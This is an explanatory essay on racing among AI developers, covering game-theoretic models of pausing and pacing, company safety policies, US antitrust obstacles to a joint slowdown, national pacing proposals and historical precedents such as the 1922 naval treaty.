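Suppose the two shops from the Sunday example face the same choice every week. Both owners stay closed until one of them opens, and from then on both open every Sunday. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. An owner who breaks the arrangement gets 4 instead of 3 that week, but 2 instead of 3 every week after. Opening gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later week, so it isn't worthwhile if next week counts for at least half as much as this week.

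The general result is roughly that, if players care enough about the future, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. This is the folk theorem, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits in this form to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986). Endless racing is usually also an equilibrium, so repeated play makes restraint possible but not certain.

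The argument fails if both owners know which round is the last. If they know that the street will close after the tenth Sunday, both will open that day, because a breach can't be punished later. They then have nothing to lose by opening on the ninth Sunday either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier Sunday, back to the first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes this as backward induction. In experiments with a known number of rounds, however, people often cooperate early on and stop towards the end, according to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Some theorists would also relax the definition of equilibrium. Under the definition in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), three Sundays would be enough to keep both shops closed.

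An AI race might have a finish line, a level of capability at which the first developer to arrive can never be caught. Its rivals could then no longer deter it by threatening to resume racing. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares near and distant finish lines. Some of its simulated developers are always careful, some are always careless, and some start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. When the finish line is near and the prize is large, copying doesn't help, because the careless developer is already ahead by the time its rival reacts. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, it spreads even when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, a range in which everyone would be better off careful. When the finish line is very distant, copying works well even if monitoring is weak.

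In that model a disaster hurts only the careless developer, but the point about timing holds no matter who is hurt. It also suggests that talk of an imminent breakthrough can itself undermine restraint, as Han and colleagues warn.

When danger builds up over a race, it can create a dilemma that doesn't exist in any single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players each earn 2 a round and two careful ones each earn 1, so carelessness looks better for both. Over the whole race, the totals are 68 for careless play and 59 for careful play, before accounting for any disaster. If the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%, both players would do better on average by being careful throughout.

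### How far rivals go when stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning money from its existing technology. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. The hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

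Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profits from continuing against the percentage risk of disaster. Suppose a firm's rival has stopped for good, and one more month of development would raise all the firm's future profits by 3%. The firm would continue if the chance of disaster that month were 2%, and stop if it were 4%.

This comparison gives an upper limit on how far the race can go when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. The limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would advance no further. That is the most favorable assumption it can make about continuing, since the rival would actually be advancing too. If one firm stops at this point, the other sees that going further alone is not worth the risk, so it stops as well. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to go past the limit.

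The race also never ends before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. This is because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from continuing as a firm with no active rival.

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year (taking a year as the unit of time) and rises by about half with each year of development. The firms split a prize that grows with their technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. The lower limit comes after about 1.9 years, when the implied chance that disaster has already happened is 44%, and the upper limit after about 3.5 years, when it is 78%. The parameters are only illustrative, but they show that firms can run an enormous risk even if they stop "in time", because perfect monitoring makes them stop at the point where going further would no longer benefit them.

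### Who stops first?

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The firm that stops first gives up its own progress at once, while its rival keeps developing until the news arrives, taking more of the first firm's profits and prolonging the risk of disaster. If the average delay is long enough, a firm can expect to lose by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race for ever and disaster is certain.

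Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is 1 a year and the discount rate is 10% a year. A year's progress adds 0.5 to the logarithm of a firm's own profits and subtracts 0.25 from its rival's. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay before a rival responds is more than 15 years. The discount rate is lower than one of the paper's conditions allows, but every payoff in the calculation is still finite. The limit is so long because racing at this hazard is close to suicidal, so stopping is worthwhile even if the rival responds slowly. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to seven years.

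With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but not immediately. Each firm wants the race to end but would rather the other stopped first, because whoever stops second keeps the better technology. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. It is short when detection is fast, because holding out gains a firm only the extra progress it makes before its rival finds out, while every day of joint racing harms both firms. In the example, the gain and the harm balance when each firm holds out for roughly the average detection delay. If that delay were a month, the race would overrun by a month or two.

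### Trust, and when faster detection backfires

So far each firm knows that the other is rational and would stop if it saw its rival stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A firm that sincerely considered the danger imaginary would behave in the same way. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

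| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping together at once and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever |

In the top zone, the paper gives an upper limit for the chance that two rational firms never stop. If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, that limit is about 4%.

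These thresholds look easy to meet because they assume a hazard so high that a disaster would probably come within a year. At a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas require a 38% chance that the rival is rational, and the middle zone disappears. Trust also helps only if it is justified. If the rival is a firm that never stops, the danger will continue however much its competitor trusted it.

Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better, because it affects the two ways of ending a race differently. If rivals agree to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens that temptation, since a firm that waits for proof soon gets it and runs little extra risk. If one firm instead stops first and hopes that the other follows, faster detection makes stopping safer, because a rational rival follows sooner.

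Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the delay is shorter, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about seven months. Between seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

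This is a reason to be wary of small improvements in monitoring, but not of monitoring itself. In the paper's example, such improvements backfire only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Firms that put the chance higher can go straight from stopping together to being willing to stop first.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Real developers can resume after a pause, or slow down without stopping. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows for both by letting each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a hazard. Pausing does not remove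 the hazard until the threshold catches up with the leading firm's capability, because existing models remain dangerous.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, h, everywhere above the threshold. Let a be the effect of a firm's own capability on its profits and b the effect of its rival's, so that profits grow at a rate of a − b when both firms race. Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and that r is the rate at which future profits lose value. Per dollar of current profit, the two joint strategies are worth:

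- *Racing:* 1/(r + h − (a − b)). Profits grow quickly, but a disaster could end them at any time.
- *Pacing:* 1/(r − g(a − b)). Both firms advance at speed g, so profits grow more slowly and there is no danger.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b). The right-hand side is the profit growth lost by pacing. If a − b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the hazard h must be at least 0.1 a year, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year.

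Two firms can both prefer joint pacing and still race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their shared preference is enough to make pacing an equilibrium here only because the firms start level at the threshold and see each other's capability immediately. Under those conditions, a firm that speeds up starts a race, which it likes less than pacing.

Even then, racing may be an equilibrium too. When a rival races regardless, its progress will eat into a firm's profits whatever the firm does. By slowing down, the firm gives up the whole benefit of its own progress, a, and not just a − b. If the two are level, it doesn't even reduce the danger, because the rival now sets the frontier. Only a firm in the lead can buy a spell of safety by slowing alone, and this is worth doing only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, that cutoff is 0.25:

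| Hazard per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing; permanent joint pacing is impossible |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing; racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle band, the firms have a problem of trust, much as in a stag hunt. The possibility of a race can also keep them pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, under which any departure starts a permanent race, sustains pacing in this band as long as each firm still prefers pacing.

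The bottom band rules out permanent pacing, but not necessarily other kinds of partial cooperation. The paper rules out all of those only when r + h is above (a² + b²)/(a − b), which is 1.7 with these numbers, and few firms are that impatient.

An agreement to pace is also easier to reach before capability is far ahead of safety. Suppose h = 0.2 and r = 0.3, so that both firms would choose to pace at the threshold. If they are already well above it, they must first wait for safety to catch up, earning no extra profit and still at risk. According to the model's formulas, level firms will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 1.6 years. If it is longer, they race, although the danger is just as real.

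Faster progress on safety shortens the wait and lets the firms advance more quickly without danger, so they give up less by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. A hazard of 0.2 would then be in the top band instead of the middle one.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead, and by the time its rival speeds up too, that lead is permanent.

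In the middle band, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if this lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before (a = 0.5, b = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3), the longest lag that pacing can survive is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing, because even a modest head start can then tempt them to race. If they are confident that the danger is large, pacing can survive long delays in detection. The paper suggests that outside evaluators embedded in each company could shorten or eliminate these delays, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan, though how well evaluators could do this in practice is a separate question.

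A shorter lag never hurts in this model, though it sometimes does in *Racing to Ruin*. This model has no crazy types, and a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not cooperate, so it risks less by going first. In this respect the model is closer to the real industry, where OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident without leaving the race. But it leaves out the distrust that can make a shorter lag harmful in *Racing to Ruin*. A model with both distrust and the option to speed up again might give a different answer about faster detection.

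### More rivals, other motives and different beliefs

Both papers model two firms, while the AI race has at least half a dozen serious competitors. Fudenberg and Koh also prove the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* for any number of firms, and for cases in which each active firm adds to the danger or the danger persists after everyone has stopped. But the proof requires every firm to see every stop immediately and to know that all the others are rational.

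The results about trust are less likely to hold when there are many rivals. If a developer gives each of five rivals an 80% chance of stopping, and the chances are independent, it should expect all five to stop only about a third of the time. Adding rivals also increases the danger in older models. In the bitter rivals example from *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. Han and colleagues also find that carelessness spreads over a wider range of risk levels in larger groups.

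Fudenberg and Koh's firms start out identical, or nearly so. Unequal rivals may behave differently, and not always worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true of any laggard if hostility is only moderate. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal between unequal rivals in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether the deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

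The firms in these models care only about profit, so they lose only future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Governments might care mainly about power relative to a rival, which would make b almost as large as a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.45, the lower cutoff in the constant-hazard example drops to 0.025 a year and the upper one stays at 0.25. Two such governments would prefer pacing at almost any serious level of danger, but fear of each other could keep them racing across a very wide range of those levels.

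Both papers also assume that profits grow smoothly and that no developer ever wins outright. If a short lead could become decisive, speeding up would be worth far more than either paper assumes, and the threat to race in response would come too late. The optimistic results therefore depend on nobody being able to win outright, which is unsettled.

The assumption that the risk is known may matter most. It means that the firms know the odds of disaster and agree on them, though they do not know where disaster lies. Suppose that in the example with limits of 1.9 and 3.5 years, one firm thinks the hazard is half what the other thinks. If the worried firm stops at 3.5 years, the other will carry on alone until about 4.4. Perfect monitoring does not help, because the more optimistic firm can see that its rival has stopped but disagrees with the reason.

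The lower cutoff for pacing should still apply when firms disagree about the hazard, but each firm's own estimate must be above it. With the earlier numbers, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.05 a year prefers racing to pacing. Even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.2 and threatens to race unless both slow down, the threat gives the optimistic firm no reason to slow down, because it would welcome the race.

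## Can developers slow down without a treaty between governments?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models slow down without signing anything, by watching each other. Real developers could try the same, or they could sign an agreement, or their own government could impose a slower pace on all of them. None of these options requires a treaty with China, although competition from China limits how much they can slow development.

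### One company alone

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would not pause alone because doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It said everyone might end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that a single lab would achieve little and points out that no lab paused after the open letter of 2023 because none could be confident that the others would follow.

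The argument is weaker against a short pause by the leader. If a developer with a three-month lead stops, nobody advances the frontier until the second developer catches up, so the world gets three extra months before it has to deal with more capable systems. After that, the second developer takes the lead, and continuing the pause adds no further delay. A leader can give up its lead to gain time, but only once, and doing so may not be worth it if the new leader is reckless.

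Amodei thinks a company can do more by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He says the method works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the lead.

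Something like this happened when Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. But customers who want a better model have no obvious reason to reward a company for holding one back, so example is more likely to spread inspection, which costs little, than slowness. (Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.)

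The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the bargain is worthwhile. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's race for the lead makes its rivals race for superintelligence too, while the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value.

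### Should the laggard stop first?

A different argument is that the developer in second place has the most to gain by pausing. If it is going to lose anyway, it should prefer to lose to a rival that has time to be careful. If it pauses, the leader can slow down too, since the leader will win either way and would rather win safely.

For the laggard, this reasoning requires four things to be true:

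- It cannot catch up at present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down so much of its own accord that the laggard could overtake it.
- The laggard would rather live with the leader's victory than risk a disaster.
- The first to finish takes everything, so a good second place is worth nothing extra.

The leader must be able to see whether the laggard resumes racing, and must be sure of still winning if it does. The leader can't be sure of that if a new method could let the laggard jump ahead.

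If these assumptions hold, the laggard doesn't need to be confident that the leader will respond. Suppose disaster is 40% likely if both carry on and 30% likely if the leader slows down, and the laggard's pause has a one-in-four chance of persuading the leader to slow down. Pausing then cuts the risk from 40% to 37.5%, and the laggard gives up nothing.

But even a small chance of winning can give the laggard reason to keep racing. If victory is worth 1, disaster 0 and a safe defeat 0.6, the laggard should keep racing when its chance of finishing first, assuming no disaster, is more than about 6%. If a safe defeat is worth only 0.2, the cutoff is about 1%. This is why a weak laggard may keep racing in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

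Few AI developers have so little chance of winning. Anthropic came from behind to overtake OpenAI on revenue, and second place in a market this large pays very well. A leader also has little reason to slow down if only one of several laggards stops. The argument would apply better late in a race, once one developer was clearly too far ahead to catch, but by then a pause of a few months might be too short to make the leader's system safe.

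### What companies have promised about their rivals

Developers have written their policies with less careful rivals in mind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

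Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved away from unilateral restraint. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival developed equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

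Each of these clauses is reasonable for one company, but if every developer has one, a single careless release can lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective slows this decline but does not prevent it.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would take one developer out of the race when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify and how close they are. It is still competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so either it thinks neither meets the conditions or it does not feel bound by the promise.

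### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

If no company will slow down much alone, the obvious remedy is for several to slow down together, but in the United States this could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

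How risky it is depends on the design. Felstead compares three versions of Alaga and Schuett's test-triggered pause:

| Design | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one lab's failed test still cuts another's output |
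| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | Highest, because a court may condemn it per se |

Commitments, notices, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety is a poor legal defence for limiting competition itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

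Courts have been more open to safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and if the procedures prevent members with a commercial interest from influencing them. But the case also shows how companies can misuse standard-setting. Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code.

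Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by test results, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from an AI company. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and the risk of having to pay three times the damage if the company loses.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

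*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, have no leaked emails or secret minutes, and do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that he knew of the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, which they cite as proof of intent.

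The lawsuit's weak point is that the companies had not agreed on a pace, or even on what "slow" meant. Publicly agreeing that a slowdown would be good is different from agreeing to carry one out. The lawsuit may still make companies more guarded about discussing a slowdown.

Altman's position is sound for much of what developers could do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways for labs to cooperate. Unlike these measures or admitting evaluators, a shared speed limit requires a limit on output, so it is the measure for which waiting for legal cover makes the most sense.

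### Ways to make it lawful

The lightest remedy is advice from the agencies that enforce competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security, a category of cooperation that they would promise not to prosecute. It also wants the safe harbour to exclude cartel behaviour.

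A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue. ProMarket recommends this for a coalition of companies formed to defend against AI-assisted hacking, to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Such a letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because it does not bind consumers or state attorneys general.

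The government could also lead the talks. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets officials bring companies together to draw up a voluntary agreement for national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Congress wrote the provision mainly to increase supply, so officials would have to interpret it broadly to cover an agreement to slow AI development.

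Congress could go further and pass an antitrust exemption. An article in Lawfare in March 2026 suggested copying the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at specified capability levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely remedy in the near term. An American exemption would not protect the companies abroad, and Constantin notes that there is nobody in Europe they could ask for a similar waiver.

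Many competition experts oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a panel of antitrust specialists rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One panelist cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, because advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment.

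People may reasonably worry that a joint slowdown would work like a cartel, because each developer would save a lot of money on training while still selling its existing models. Even developers with honest motives would be tempted by those savings. An agreement would be easier to defend if outsiders set the limit, if it covered only dangerous abilities, and if the companies still had to compete on price.

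### A pledge that waits for rivals

Even with legal protection, developers would still fear being the only one to stop. A conditional pledge could remove that fear, because it binds nobody until enough others have signed. Some American states, for example, have promised their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined.

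Suppose two developers are in the stag hunt where a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each and a joint race 0.1, and they can sign an agreement to pause that binds only if both sign. A developer that signs gets 0.5 if its rival signs and 0.1 if the rival doesn't. A developer that refuses gets 0.1 either way, so signing can only help. The same holds in the prisoner's dilemma where a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each and a joint race 0.3. Each developer would most like to race while the other pauses, but it can't get that outcome by refusing to sign, because the rival would then be free to race too.

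With more developers, the pledge has to set how many must sign before it takes effect. If all of them must sign, one refusal blocks it, but if four out of five are enough, the fifth can keep racing while its rivals are paused. The best threshold is probably the size of the smallest group that could pause without fearing the developers outside it, and that group might still have to include Chinese developers. A developer that expects to win the race, or thinks the danger isn't real, may not want a joint pause on any terms.

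In June, Anthropic came close to making a conditional pledge when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. But it did not commit to this, and it noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pledge that specified these terms would also be the kind of formal agreement most exposed to antitrust law. A court is unlikely to enforce a contract it considers illegal, so the signatories might have to make government approval another condition.

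### One country alone

A national law would bind every developer in the country at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival, and competition law would no longer stand in the way. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, thinks the US government could impose a slower pace almost immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways to do it:

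- *Stop training.* Companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The group sees this as a stopgap.
- *Ration computing power.* At least 70%, for example, goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for raising capability. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the safety share. A company that slipped other work into it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals.
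- *Build new models only with older ones.* Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This has little effect if AI is not speeding up AI research much, so people who doubt that it will can accept the rule cheaply.
- *Cap the risk.* Independent assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, and the government sets a monthly limit.

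The group considers the last option the best if the government runs it well, because it rewards safer methods as well as slower ones. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked.

To illustrate this option, the group supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could be allowed a risk of roughly 1% a month. Their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a longer slowdown would need a stricter limit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

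The 40% remains because of Amodei's limit on any slowdown by democracies, which is that it cannot use up more than their lead. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and slows to a fraction u of full speed, while its rival continues at full speed. The rival closes the gap by 1 − u months every month and catches up after L/(1 − u) months. By then the leader has delayed its own progress by L months. A country that is five months ahead can stop for five months or go at half speed for ten, but either way it delays its progress by five months.

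Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that it had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security. He partly blamed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead at two to three months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities Amodei wants to lead in and by how much, and why a small advantage in models should matter more than manufacturing or energy.

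In reply to Amodei's limit, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose that a share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, so that when the leader slows to a fraction u of its full speed, the follower's speed is (1 − d) + du. A leader that starts L months ahead can then gain L/(1 − d) months before the follower catches up. With a five-month lead, that is 10 months if d is 0.5 and 25 months if d is 0.8.

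Nobody knows what d is. Distillation has helped China catch up, but that does not show how fast Chinese developers would go without new American models to copy. A pause would also take time to slow them down, because they could keep learning from existing models. The slowdown would fade as they caught up, because there would be little left to copy. Under the rationing plan, the published research would also be available in China.

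If American companies prevented theft and distillation, their lead would probably grow, but slowing down would then do less to slow China. Anthropic argues that action against distillation, together with tighter controls on chip exports, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave room for a much longer slowdown. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, which might lead it to race harder.

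Smaller safety measures would hardly affect the American lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. That estimate does not cover a pause or a strict speed limit.

The AI Futures Project would also let Washington adjust the national limit in response to China, tightening it if Beijing adopted similar rules and relaxing it if China sped up. Two governments could slow each other down this way without signing a treaty, but each would need to see what the other's developers were doing.

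## When have earlier rivals stopped a race?

Rivals have slowed races before, sometimes by treaty and sometimes by matching each other's restraint. Governments limited battleships in 1922, nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963, and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Competing biologists stopped some genetic experiments in 1974. In all four cases, the rivals stopped one activity but kept other ways to compete.

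### Battleships, 1922

Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy, but the United States and Japan were building faster. An American programme begun in 1916 would have given the United States the stronger battle fleet by the mid-1920s. The historian John Maurer writes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that Britain first tried restraint on its own, cancelling three large warships at the end of the war and hoping the Americans would slow down too. The Americans kept building, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete.

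That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with an offer that surprised the admirals. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers), a total of 845,740 tons according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on 15 of these ships, which were new. Hughes said in his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

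President Warren Harding was also ready for a refusal. He told a journalist that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" at first, but that the United States would race if the others did not agree. A refusal would have helped him persuade a reluctant Congress to pay for more ships. Japan's naval leaders told their chief delegate that if the talks failed, the race would intensify and Japan could not match American numbers, according to documents quoted by Costlow (2022), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy.

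The Washington Naval Treaty, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start building new capital ships for ten years.

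Each of the three main powers gave up something it valued:

- *Britain* accepted equality with the United States in battleships and ended its alliance with Japan.
- *The United States* gave up its coming lead and the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines.
- *Japan* gave up most of its building programme and accepted 60% of American tonnage, although its navy thought it needed 70% to win a war.

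The ban on new Pacific fortifications made up for Japan's lower ratio. Without forward bases, an American fleet would arrive in Asian waters weakened, so Japan would dominate the western Pacific. Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had hurried to finish, and in return the other two powers each got two extra ships. Maurer thinks that after another year of construction, governments might have found the unfinished ships too costly to scrap.

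The treaty had no inspectors, but governments had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, and American naval attachés in Tokyo learned a good deal from newspapers and the Japanese navy's publications, according to Munson, an American naval officer.

The historian Roger Dingman writes in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute that governments scrapped their ships as agreed. A second treaty in 1930 extended the building halt to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later, nearly 15 years after the first treaty was signed.

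Meanwhile, the competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit submarines. It limited aircraft carriers, but navies had so few that they could build many more before reaching the limit. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how the United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into carriers. Two of the Japanese conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

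### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a moratorium on nuclear test explosions without a treaty, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The United States had the largest arsenal of the three. All three gave up the chance to test new designs, but their laboratories could keep designing weapons and preparing tests.

The test ban talks stalled over inspection. The United States wanted inspection settled as part of a treaty, while the Soviet Union wanted the treaty first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how few nuclear weapons they could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles therefore made agreement harder.

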